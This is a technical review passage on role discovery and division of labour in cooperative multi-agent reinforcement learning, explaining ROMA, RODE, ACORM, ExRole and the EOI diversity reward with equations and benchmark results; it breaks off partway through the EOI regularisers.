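# Role Discovery and Division of Labour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Role Encoders Compared with Reward Shaping

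## Teams that share one reward and often one network

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, cameras or characters in a game, learn by trial and error in the same environment. In the cooperative form, agents receive a single reward for what the team achieves. Many team tasks call for a division of labour, also called specialisation, in which agents settle into consistently different behaviours that complement one another. Role discovery is the attempt to have agents find such a division during training, without a designer defining and assigning the jobs. A role here means a pattern of behaviour suited to one part of the task, which an agent may hold briefly or throughout.

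*The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) gives a small example of a task in which agents do badly by behaving alike. Two camera agents have to capture two moving targets, and the team earns +1 for each capture. Target 1 is closer and slower, so both agents soon learn to chase it and then rarely explore target 2. Chasing the targets one after the other wastes time, and under a tight time limit it may be impossible to capture both. The best plan is to split up at once, but the team reward doesn't indicate which agent should chase which target, and two identical learners have no obvious way to decide.

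### The cooperative setting

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it roughly as follows. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ that the agents generally cannot fully observe. Agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$ based on its own history of observations and actions. The agents act simultaneously, and their joint action $\mathbf{a}$ determines, with some randomness, the next state. The team receives one reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that together maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what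 an agent has observed into an action.

Amato notes that finding the best set of policies exactly is NEXP-complete, so computation time can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. Practical methods therefore approximate, and most make the problem easier by using more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. In a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations and actions, but once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. It affects the division of labour because agents that cannot confer must each work out their part from their own network and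 inputs.

### From individual values to a team value

Much of the work on roles builds on QMIX, a method that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in *QMIX* (2018). QMIX learns action values: estimates of how much reward will follow if the agents take certain actions now. A table of values for every joint action would be unmanageable (five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions), so QMIX assembles the team's value from individual ones:

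1. Each agent's network takes in the current observation and the agent's last action, keeps a running memory of the history, and outputs one number $Q_i$ for every action open to that agent.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest number, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.
3. During training, a further network, the mixing network, combines the numbers for the chosen actions into one team value, $Q_{tot}$.
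4. The algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with the reward that the team actually received plus the discounted team value at the next step. It then adjusts all the networks to shrink the squared difference.
5. After training, the mixing network is no longer necessary. The agents keep only their own networks.

The mixing network obeys one constraint. Raising any agent's number may never lower the team value:

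$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The joint action with the highest team value is therefore the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action, so finding it doesn't require searching through the 100,000 combinations. An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), meets the same condition by adding up the agents' individual values. QMIX allows any increasing combination of them, and this combination can change with the state.

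The constraint limits which games QMIX can represent. The longer journal version, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), shows this with two small games in which two agents each choose A or B. In the first, the team gets 0 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. B is the better choice whatever the partner does, and QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly. The second game changes only the payoff for two As, from 0 to 2. A is then the best reply to A and B the best reply to B, so QMIX cannot represent the game. The same holds whenever an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

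The two cameras are in this position if they choose their targets simultaneously, since each camera's better target is the one the other doesn't choose. A QMIX team can still learn one of the two good splits, but it has to rate the mirror-image split no higher than both cameras choosing the same target, and the two agents need different individual values. The second condition is a problem when both agents run on the same network.

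### One network for everyone

Under parameter sharing, all agents use one network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard reasons for sharing: it leaves far fewer parameters to learn, and each agent's experience trains all the others. With ten agents, each environment step yields ten training examples for the shared network. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, use the example of a team of robots running a restaurant, where it would be wasteful for every cook to learn separately how to chop ingredients.

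The drawback of sharing one network is that agents in similar situations act alike, because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Two cameras with the same view and the same history get identical values and follow the same target unless a random move separates them. Li and colleagues show the same effect in football, where players with shared weights all crowd around the ball. The problem persists. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) open *Prism* by observing that fully shared networks often collapse into homogeneous behaviour.

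The obvious alternative is to give each agent its own network. Agents can then develop different behaviours, but each learns only from its own experience, and the number of parameters grows with the size of the team. Christianos and colleagues found it infeasible to train 200 separate networks in one of their tasks.

As a compromise, most implementations add an agent ID to the shared network's input. The ID is usually a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the agent's position and zeros elsewhere, so the second of four agents gets (0, 1, 0, 0). Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single function can then represent every agent's best policy, because no two agents ever have the same input. The proof does not show that training will find that function.

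In practice, a shared network with agent IDs often does not learn as well as separate networks. Christianos and colleagues compared the two, along with a shared network without IDs, on a task in which agents must move to the landmark of their own colour without being able to see that colour. With 30 agents and five colours, separate networks reached a return of about −401 (closer to zero is better), the shared network with IDs −547, and the shared network without IDs −1,438. The last result is expected, because agents without IDs could not tell which landmark was theirs. Agents with IDs had that information but still did worse than those with separate networks. In a related test, the researchers enlarged the network in proportion to the number of colours, and it still failed to learn the task properly. They conjectured that updates for one agent were undoing what the network had learned for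 another, and that size was not the obstacle.

In another task from the same study, 16 robots in a simulated warehouse earn a reward only for delivering a shelf of the right colour, which rarely happens by chance. Separate networks scored only 0.33, while the shared network with IDs scored 21.3. Christianos and colleagues think sharing the network pooled the scarce rewards into a signal strong enough to learn from.

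*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) isolates the trade-off with two games. The Specialisation game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the Synchronisation game rewards them for choosing the same action. In both games, the agents observe the team's previous actions. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Specialisation: shared | Specialisation: shared with ID | Synchronisation: separate | Synchronisation: shared | Synchronisation: shared with ID |
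|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, the ID recovers little of the reward lost through sharing in the first game and cuts the reward by nearly half in the second. These are toy games with single-layer networks and a basic learning algorithm, so the gaps will probably differ in size on larger tasks. The direction of the results still agrees with the coloured landmarks, in that an ID makes specialisation possible without making it easy to learn.

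### Generating weights

An ID enters the network as one more input, and all agents still share every weight behind the input layer. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can make those weights differ between agents too. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the name. If a policy network has 1,000 weights, the system learns a function that produces all 1,000 from a short signal, instead of learning them directly. A different signal gives a different policy. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, class labels and random noise among the signals in use. The two networks learn together because the task error passes back through the generated weights and adjusts the hypernetwork.

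QMIX uses hypernetworks to turn the full state into the weights of the mixing network. To divide labour, a hypernetwork can generate the agents' own weights instead. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) does this using a role embedding, a short vector that represents the agent's current role. A role encoder computes the embedding from the agent's observation, and a hypernetwork called the role decoder turns it into parameters for the agent's network. Agents with similar roles then get similar networks and in effect share what they learn, while agents with different roles can diverge.

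### Paying agents to be different

The other approach leaves the network's structure largely alone and changes the reward. Reward shaping means adding a term to the task reward in order to steer learning. A diversity reward is a shaping term, computed by the learning system itself, that pays agents for behaving distinguishably. In the simplest form an agent learns from

$$r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, r_{\text{diversity}},$$

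where $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts.

To put a number on "distinguishably", researchers mostly use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the agent's identity $I$ and its observation $O$, it is

$$\mathrm{MI}(I;O) = H(I) - H(I \mid O).$$

$H(I)$ is the entropy of the identity, meaning the uncertainty about which agent it is before seeing the observation. $H(I \mid O)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose there are two agents and two rooms, and one agent is picked at random. Each agent is equally likely, so $H(I)$ is 1 bit. If agent 1 is always in the left room and agent 2 always in the right, knowing the room removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If both agents spend half their time in each room, knowing the room doesn't help identify the agent, and the mutual information is 0. If each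 agent spends 90% of its time in its own room, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

A system can turn this into a reward by training a classifier to guess the agent from the observation and rewarding each agent according to the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. This is the core of EOI, Jiang and Lu's method. In the two-room case, an agent with a room to itself receives close to 1 per step, and an agent that mixes evenly with the other receives about 0.5. Because this reward depends on being recognisable, two cameras that follow the same target from opposite sides can receive the full amount and still miss the second target. The task reward has to provide the incentive to cover both targets.

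### The test tasks

Four kinds of task recur in the experiments. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one army unit and has a limited field of view. Ellis, Cook and colleagues introduced its successor in *SMACv2* (2022) after finding that, on many of the old maps, a policy given only the time step and its agent ID could win a fair share of battles. SMACv2 randomizes the teams and starting positions in every battle. *Google Research Football* (2019) provides a physics-based 3D football simulator with practice scenarios of increasing difficulty. Grid worlds are small boards on which agents move one cell at a time and typically see only nearby cells.

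### Roles or rewards

Jiang and Lu compared the two approaches directly in a grid world where four firefighters start in the same burning area. They reported that ROMA "converges slower" than QMIX with their diversity reward, and they offered two explanations. One is that generating varied network parameters is a less efficient way to get varied behaviour than rewarding it. The other is that a role encoder that works from local observations will produce similar embeddings for agents with the same first observation, so the agents begin by behaving alike and distinct roles have trouble emerging.

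These explanations have different implications. If generating parameters is inherently slow, it should be slow regardless of where the agents start or what signal the hypernetwork receives. If identical observations are the cause, the problem is the encoder's input, and a hypernetwork that takes the agent's ID instead would receive a different signal for each agent from the first step.

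## Role embeddings that generate an agent's parameters

ROMA, which Jiang and Lu found slower than their diversity reward, is based on the view that agents should share what they learn while their jobs are similar and otherwise keep it separate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a pin takes up to eighteen tasks. Some workers there do similar jobs, but only some of the time, so neither one shared network nor a separate network for each worker suits the factory.

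An agent ID stays fixed, so it cannot represent a change of job. In a StarCraft battle, a wounded soldier should switch from acting like the healthy soldiers to acting like the other wounded ones. If the network computes the soldier's role from its current situation, that role can move close to theirs, and the soldier benefits from what they have already learned. Wang and colleagues call such roles dynamic. They also want roles to be identifiable, meaning that a role carries enough information about the agent's behaviour, and specialised, meaning that agents with similar roles concentrate on similar sub-tasks. The role encoder makes roles dynamic, and ROMA adds one loss for each of the other two properties.

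### One step of the algorithm

ROMA extends QMIX. Each agent's value network has an input layer that reads the observation, a recurrent layer of 64 units that carries the history, and an output layer that gives one value per action. All agents share the input and recurrent layers, but the output layer depends on the agent's role. At each time step:

1. The role encoder $f$, which all agents share, takes agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution in three dimensions.
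2. The algorithm samples three numbers from that distribution. They are the agent's role embedding, $\rho_i$.
3. The role decoder $g$ turns the three numbers into the parameters of the output layer.
4. The agent computes its action values with this layer and chooses an action as in QMIX.
5. During training, the error in QMIX's team value flows back through the generated layer and adjusts the decoder and the encoder.

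In symbols, with $\theta_i$ for the generated parameters:

$$(\mu_i,\sigma_i)=f(o_i),\qquad \rho_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i),\qquad \theta_i=g(\rho_i).$$

On MMM2, one of the hardest SMAC maps, a team of one Medivac (an aircraft that heals), two Marauders and seven Marines faces 12 enemies. Each agent has 18 possible actions, so its output layer has 64 × 18 weights and 18 biases. The three numbers in an agent's role embedding therefore determine 1,170 parameters. Two agents with nearby roles get almost the same layer, and an update for one changes the other's layer in much the same way. Agents with distant roles interfere less, but ROMA only partly separates their learning because they still share the decoder's own weights.

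These steps alone do not make the roles meaningful. The encoder could give every agent the same role, or roles that change erratically from one timestep to the next. The two added losses are meant to prevent this.

### Tying the role to the agent's past

The encoder sees only the current observation, so a small change in the scene can produce a large change in the role. The output layer then changes too, and learning becomes unstable. To make roles steadier, Wang and colleagues link each role to the agent's trajectory $\tau_i$, its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. They aim to maximise the mutual information between role and trajectory, given the current observation. Leaving out the indices for agent and time, this is

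$$\mathrm{MI}(\rho;\tau\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\rho\mid\tau,o)}{p(\rho\mid o)}\right].$$

The algorithm cannot compute the numerator directly. ROMA replaces it with the estimate $q_\xi(\rho\mid\tau,o)$ of a further network, the trajectory encoder, which guesses the role from the agent's history. The substitution leaves a remainder:

$$\mathrm{MI}(\rho;\tau\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q_\xi(\rho\mid\tau,o)}{p(\rho\mid o)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho\mid\tau,o)\,\|\,q_\xi(\rho\mid\tau,o)\big)\Big].$$

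$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the mutual information. This is the variational bound. Because ROMA samples the role from a distribution that depends only on the observation, the bound equals minus the divergence between that distribution and the trajectory encoder's guess. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the identifiability loss:

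$$\mathcal{L}_I=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho\mid o)\,\|\,q_\xi(\rho\mid\tau,o)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is small when the trajectory encoder can predict the role that the role encoder assigns at the current step. In the implementation, the trajectory encoder makes this prediction from the state of the agent's recurrent layer at the previous step. A role that changes sharply with every new observation is hard to predict from that state, so the loss favours roles that persist.

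If the role depends only on the current observation and random noise, the trajectory provides no further information about the role once the observation is known. The true mutual information between role and trajectory, given the observation, is therefore zero whatever the encoder does, and the bound can rise only to zero. In effect, $\mathcal{L}_I$ penalises unpredictable roles but cannot add information about the agent's past to them.

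### Similar roles or different behaviour

Two agents that behave alike could still have distant roles under $\mathcal{L}_I$, which would keep them from learning from each other. The specialisation loss is based on the rule that every pair of agents should have either similar roles or different behaviour.

To judge whether agent $i$'s role would suit agent $j$, ROMA uses the mutual information between $i$'s role and $j$'s trajectory. Raising this for every pair would give the whole team the same role. Wang and colleagues therefore train a network $d_\phi$ that takes two trajectories and outputs a dissimilarity, and they require that

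$$\mathrm{MI}(\rho_i;\tau_j\mid o_j)+d_\phi(\tau_i,\tau_j)>U\quad\text{for all } i\neq j,$$

with as few non-zero dissimilarities as possible. They rescale both terms to lie between 0 and 1 and set the threshold $U$ to 1. Suppose two Marines fire side by side and each one's role fits the other's trajectory at 0.9. A dissimilarity of 0.1 is then enough to reach the threshold. If a Marine's role fits the Medivac's trajectory at only 0.1, the pair needs a dissimilarity of 0.9. The preference for few non-zero dissimilarities matters because $d_\phi$ could otherwise output 1 for every pair and satisfy the rule without regard to the roles.

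A training algorithm that follows gradients can handle neither a count of non-zero entries nor the exact mutual information. ROMA replaces the count with the Frobenius norm of the matrix $D$ of dissimilarities, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the mutual information it again uses a bound:

$$\mathrm{MI}(\rho_i;\tau_j\mid o_j)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\xi(\rho_i\mid\tau_j,o_j)\big].$$

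This bound drops two terms, a KL divergence and the entropy of the role distribution, and it holds only if neither is negative. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, so the implementation keeps every variance at 0.1 or above. As a side effect, roles always contain some noise, and two agents with identical observations, for instance at the first time step, still sample slightly different roles. The resulting loss uses the trajectory encoder's probability itself, without the logarithm:

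$$\mathcal{L}_D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|D\|_F-\sum_{i\neq j}\min\{q_\xi(\rho_i\mid\tau_j,o_j)+d_\phi(\tau_i,\tau_j),\,U\}\Big].$$

The minimum caps each pair's term at $U$, so once a pair reaches $U$, making its two roles more alike does not improve the loss. But the loss does not require different roles either, since a team in which every role fits every trajectory could meet the requirement with all dissimilarities at zero. The incentive to divide the work therefore has to come from the task reward, whereas a diversity reward would supply that incentive directly.

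The full objective adds the two losses to QMIX's squared error, $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D,\qquad \lambda_I=10^{-4},\quad \lambda_D=10^{-2}.$$

Wang and colleagues chose the two weights by grid search and kept them fixed in all experiments. After training, the agents need only the role encoder, the role decoder and their value networks.

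### Results on StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six SMAC maps and on three maps they designed to include larger teams. They trained each method with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. The baselines were QMIX, COMA, QTRAN, MAVEN and independent learners (each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment). ROMA outperformed all of them, both on maps with a single unit type and on maps with mixed teams. Its lead was larger on maps with ten or more agents, where there is more work to divide.

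The ROMA paper tests where the method's advantage came from by removing parts of ROMA and altering QMIX on three maps: MMM2, 10m_vs_11m (ten Marines against eleven) and one of the new maps.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| ROMA without either added loss | No wins on MMM2; worse than QMIX on two of the three maps |
| ROMA with only the identifiability loss | Slightly better than with neither; steadier training on 10m_vs_11m |
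| ROMA with only the specialisation loss | A larger improvement than the identifiability loss gave |
| QMIX with a separate network for each agent | Slower to learn than ordinary QMIX |
| QMIX enlarged to about ROMA's number of parameters | Did not match ROMA |

An encoder and a decoder are thus not enough. Without the two losses, ROMA still generates a different output layer for each role, but it mostly did worse than a method with no roles. The identifiability loss had only a minor effect, which fits its derivation, in which it can steady the roles but adds no information to them.

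The comparison with the enlarged QMIX rules out model size alone as the explanation for ROMA's lead. However, the experiments lack a control that keeps the encoder and both losses but feeds the role into an ordinary shared network as an extra input. They therefore show that well-organised roles help, but not that roles must generate parameters to do so.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the roles during one training run on MMM2. The roles were random at the start. By six million steps, the Medivac's role had moved away from the others and the team had begun to win. Between six and ten million steps, the Marines' and Marauders' roles separated and the win rate rose further. The timing fits the idea that specialisation improves play, but better play could also have made the unit types easier to tell apart.

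On the same map, the average learned dissimilarity was 0.96 between trajectories of different unit types and 0.08 between trajectories of the same type, so the network $d_\phi$ learned to tell the types apart. This is limited evidence of a learned division of labour, because a unit that heals and a unit that shoots will have different trajectories under almost any sensible policy. Of the 22 same-type pairs in the team, 21 are pairs of Marines, so the 0.08 average mainly reflects how alike the Marines' behaviour was by this measure.

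The map with ten Marines is more informative because its units are identical. In the episode that Wang and colleagues show, the roles are first arranged by position, and the Marines spread out into an arc from which more of them can fire. A few steps later, the roles are grouped by remaining health. The healthiest Marines step forward to draw fire while the others back away and shoot from a distance. Roles, unlike fixed IDs, are supposed to allow this shifting division of labour. However, position and health are part of the observation, so a plain shared network could in principle learn the same manoeuvres. ROMA's higher win rate on this map is therefore stronger evidence for roles than the pictures are.

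### Could the decoder ignore the roles?

Besides objecting to slow learning, Jiang and Lu argue more specifically that the decoder can suffer from mode collapse, where a network produces nearly the same output for different inputs. The encoder might assign clearly different roles, but the agents would still end up with nearly the same parameters and behaviour. Jiang and Lu offer no separate experiment to support this argument.

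In ROMA, the identifiability and specialisation losses can both be low even if roles have no effect on what agents do. The identifiability loss trains the role encoder and the trajectory encoder, and the specialisation loss trains both encoders and the dissimilarity network $d_\phi$, but only the task error trains the decoder. If the decoder gave every agent the same output layer, agents with different positions and health would still have different histories. The trajectory encoder could therefore still predict their roles, and $d_\phi$ could still tell them apart, which would keep both losses low.

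The ablations are evidence against a complete collapse, at least on MMM2. If the decoder ignored its input, all agents would use one output layer, as they do in QMIX, and the encoder's role assignments would make no difference. But removing the two losses, which mainly affect how roles are assigned, reduced the team's win rate to zero. The decoder must therefore have responded to the roles, unless the losses helped in another way, such as by improving the recurrent layer whose state the trajectory encoder reads.

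The version without the losses also doesn't seem to have collapsed. If its decoder had ignored the roles, the team should have performed about as well as QMIX, but it did worse on two of the three maps. More likely, the decoder did respond to the roles, but they were noisy and poorly organised.

A partial collapse remains possible. The seven Marines on MMM2 behaved almost alike, either because they had similar roles or because the decoder treated different roles the same way. One cannot tell which from win rates. A direct test would hold an agent's observation and history fixed, swap in another agent's role, and count how often the chosen action changes.

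### Roles as sets of actions

The three later methods discussed here keep the idea of learned roles, but none of them generates a layer of weights from a role embedding, as ROMA does. RODE and one version of ExRole use the role to select parameters from an existing set. ACORM treats the role as information and doesn't use it to select or generate parameters.

RODE came from a group that again included ROMA's first author and one of its other authors. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, objected that ROMA looks for a good division of labour among all possible states and actions, which is inefficient when success takes a lot of exploration. They proposed to split up the actions first:

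1. For the first 50,000 steps, a network learns to represent each action by 20 numbers, from which it predicts the agent's next observation and the team's reward. Actions with similar effects get similar representations.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the actions into between two and five groups, depending on the enemies on the map. Each group defines a role, and the groups stay fixed from then on.
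3. Every few steps (five on most maps), a role selector chooses a role for each agent based on the agent's history.
4. Until the next choice, the agent may use only the actions in its role's group.

On a map where six units face 24 enemies, RODE produced one role for advancing, one for retreating and one for attacking. All agents share the network that encodes their histories, and each role has its own small linear layer on top. An agent that changes roles switches to the new role's layer, so RODE selects from existing parameters, whereas ROMA generates them. Agents with the same role share exactly the same layer.

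RODE had the best median win rate over eight runs on 10 of the 14 SMAC maps, including all nine hard and super hard maps. ROMA was among the methods it beat, but the comparison used results after two million steps, which is early for ROMA, which needed about six million to begin winning on MMM2. On the easy maps, RODE usually needed more experience than the other methods, probably because those maps require little exploration.

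Wang and colleagues traced most of RODE's advantage to the restriction on actions. On the three hardest maps, they tested a version that used ordinary value networks and let every role use every action. It kept the role selector and a separate policy for each role, but performed about as well as QMIX. A version that restricted each role to a random set of actions did not beat QMIX either. Role-specific parameters alone did not help, as was also the case in ROMA without its two losses. RODE's layers became useful when each had a smaller and sensibly chosen problem to solve.

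### Roles as information

ACORM keeps ROMA's role embeddings but drops the decoder. The paper describing ACORM, *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), criticises ROMA for computing roles from the current observation alone, which may not capture complex behaviour. ROMA's identifiability loss uses the agent's history during training, but its role encoder does not take that history as input. In ACORM, a recurrent network summarises everything the agent has observed and done in 128 numbers, and the role encoder turns these into a role embedding of 64 numbers.

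ACORM shapes the embeddings through contrastive learning, which trains a network to place some pairs of inputs close together and others far apart. At intervals, a clustering algorithm sorts the agents into $K$ groups according to their history summaries, with $K=3$ in the main experiments. Agents in the same group should have similar roles, and agents in different groups should not. For agent $i$ with role $z_i$ in group $C$, the loss is

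$$\mathcal{L}_K=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_j)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_j)+\sum_{k\notin C}\exp(z_i^{\top}Wz_k)},$$

where the matrix $W$ is learned and $z_i^{\top}Wz_j$ scores how similar two roles are. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when agent $i$'s role resembles those in its own group far more than those outside it. This does much the same job as ROMA's specialisation loss, but the clustering decides which agents should be alike, so ACORM needs no dissimilarity network. Unlike ROMA's loss, it also actively pushes the groups' roles apart.

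All agents share one value network. To divide credit for the team reward more accurately, the roles also feed into the mixing network during training, through an attention mechanism that weighs each agent's role according to the state of the game. The roles may therefore affect the mixing network's weights, but they do not give an agent its own parameters.

Over five runs per map, ACORM had the best results on all the super hard SMAC maps and on most of the others. It did less well without either contrastive learning or attention, but still beat QMIX on three super hard maps. Hu and colleagues compared ACORM with RODE, EOI and CDS, among others, but not with ROMA. Their results show that roles can help without a decoder, but they don't show that dropping the decoder is an improvement.

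In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues varied the number of groups. Performance hardly changed between two and five groups, except on a map with five agents, where five groups did slightly worse. Each agent then had its own group, and the loss pushed all five roles apart, which Hu and colleagues suggest hindered the team from forming a sensible composition. In an episode on MMM2, the groups cut across unit types. Midway through the battle, both Marauders were grouped with five attacking Marines, while two badly wounded Marines formed a separate group. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) later built on these contrastive roles and added a diversity reward.

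### Selecting adapter weights in language-model teams

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies learned roles to teams of language-model agents. Three agents take turns searching a collection of documents, up to six turns in total, to answer a question that requires several pieces of evidence. All three run on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and training changes only small added matrices called LoRA adapters.

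ExRole derives roles from recordings of earlier teamwork. It describes each recorded turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched so far. It then trains an encoder to predict from these numbers what the agent will do next, whether the agent will find evidence later, and how well the team will do. ExRole clusters the encoder's outputs to get the roles, and fixed rules turn each cluster into a written instruction with a name such as Researcher, Analyst or Verifier. Each agent keeps its role for the whole episode.

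In one version, ExRole-Shared, the role affects only the instruction in the agent's prompt. In the other, ExRole-Routed, it also affects the adapters, which contain 1,568 small components. Another network uses the role and the recent text to select 392 of these and adjust their strength. Since both versions use the same roles, comparing them isolates the effect of role-specific parameters, which the ROMA experiments did not do. The table gives the percentage of 200 questions that each system answered exactly right on three standard question sets.

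| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExRole-Routed | 30.0 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| ExRole-Shared | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Team without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Team with hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Team with random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Team with learned roles shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Single agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |

Selecting adapter components made no reliable difference. On MuSiQue, ExRole-Routed scored 1.5 points lower than ExRole-Shared, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to +0.5. The two versions got the same result on 195 of the 200 questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, ExRole-Routed scored 1 point higher, with an interval from −1.5 to +3.5.

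The benefit of the roles is also less certain than the first two columns suggest. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, both versions did worse than a team without roles. Liu and colleagues also trained four versions on MuSiQue for the same number of updates, with and without learned roles and with and without extra credit for useful turns. The version with both scored 30.0, the version with neither scored 29.0, and the version with only the extra credit scored 26.5. Each version was trained only once, so these gaps could be noise, but they are all much smaller than the 11.5-point gap between ExRole-Shared and the team without roles. Much of that larger gap may therefore come from differences in training.

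The roles did change how the agents behaved. Liu and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and reassigned the roles among the agents and speaking positions, which is close to the test that would answer the question about ROMA's decoder. Agents searched on 97% of their turns as Researcher, 86% as Analyst and 61% as Verifier. Different agents in the same role chose their actions in nearly the same proportions. In ExRole-Shared, the differences between roles were 60 times as large as those between agents in the same role, and in ExRole-Routed they were 48 times as large. Distinct behaviour therefore did not depend on role-specific parameters. This may not hold for ROMA, because a pretrained language model can already follow a written role description, while ROMA's networks must learn what a role means from scratch.

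## Extra rewards for behaving differently

ROMA relies on the task reward to make dividing the work worthwhile, which can be slow. If a team earns its reward only at the end of an episode, an agent that leaves a crowded room for an empty one gains nothing until it has also learned what to do there. With a diversity reward, the agent also earns something at every step for having left the crowded room.

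An extra reward for behaving differently can turn chance differences between agents into a division of labour. Agents that explore at random never have exactly the same experience. If each agent gets more reward for whatever sets it apart, it will do more of that, which sets it further apart and raises its reward again. This process doesn't require a role encoder, a role decoder or a preset number of roles. The bonus can be added to an existing algorithm, and because it is used only for learning, the agents don't need the network that computes it once training ends.

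### Paying agents to be recognised

EOI, short for "emergence of individuality", is the simplest version of this idea. One cycle of training works as follows:

1. The agents act, and the algorithm stores each observation together with the index of the agent that made it.
2. A classifier trains on samples of these pairs and outputs one probability per agent for each observation.
3. Agent $i$ learns from the reward $r+\alpha\,p(i\mid o_i)$, where $r$ is the team reward and $p(i\mid o_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to agent $i$ for its own observation.
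4. The agents shift towards observations in which the classifier recognises them. Their new observations are easier to tell apart, so the next round of training makes the classifier more certain.

Here is one round with invented numbers. Two agents move between a left and a right room, and each observes only which room it is in. By chance, agent 1 has spent 60% of its time on the left, while agent 2 has split its time evenly. Agent 1 therefore makes 60 observations in the left room for every 50 that agent 2 makes there, so a well-trained classifier gives agent 1 a probability of 60/110, or about 0.55, for the left room. For the right room, agent 1's probability is 40/90, or about 0.44. Suppose the bonus leads agent 1 to spend 80% of its time on the left and agent 2 only 30%. The classifier then trains again.

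| | Agent 1, left | Agent 1, right | Agent 2, left | Agent 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right agent, before | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the right agent, after | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, agent 1 at first earns about 0.02 more per step on the left than on the right. Agent 2 had no preference, but it now earns 0.02 more per step on the right because agent 1 is there less often. After one round, the difference grows to 0.10 for both agents. This can continue until each agent has a room to itself, unless the task reward favours a different arrangement.

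### Making small differences count

If both agents had split their time evenly, every probability would have been 0.5 and neither agent would have had a reason to move. Jiang and Lu expected something close to this at the start of training, when policies differ little and soon converge on the same easy behaviour. They therefore added two terms, called regularisers, to the classifier's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(i\mid o_i)+\beta_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\cdot\mid o_i),\,p(\cdot\mid o_i')\big)+\beta_2\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid o_i)\big).$$

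The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, called positive distance, takes an observation $o_i'$ that the same agent made up to four steps earlier and uses the cross-entropy CE to push the classifier towards the same prediction for both observations. If the classifier identifies an agent at one point on its path, it tends to identify the agent at nearby points too.

The third term is the entropy $H$ of the classifier's prediction. Penalising it makes the predictions more confident. It also raises the mutual information between identity and observation, because the training data contain the same number of observations from each agent, which fixes the uncertainty about identity before an observation is seen.

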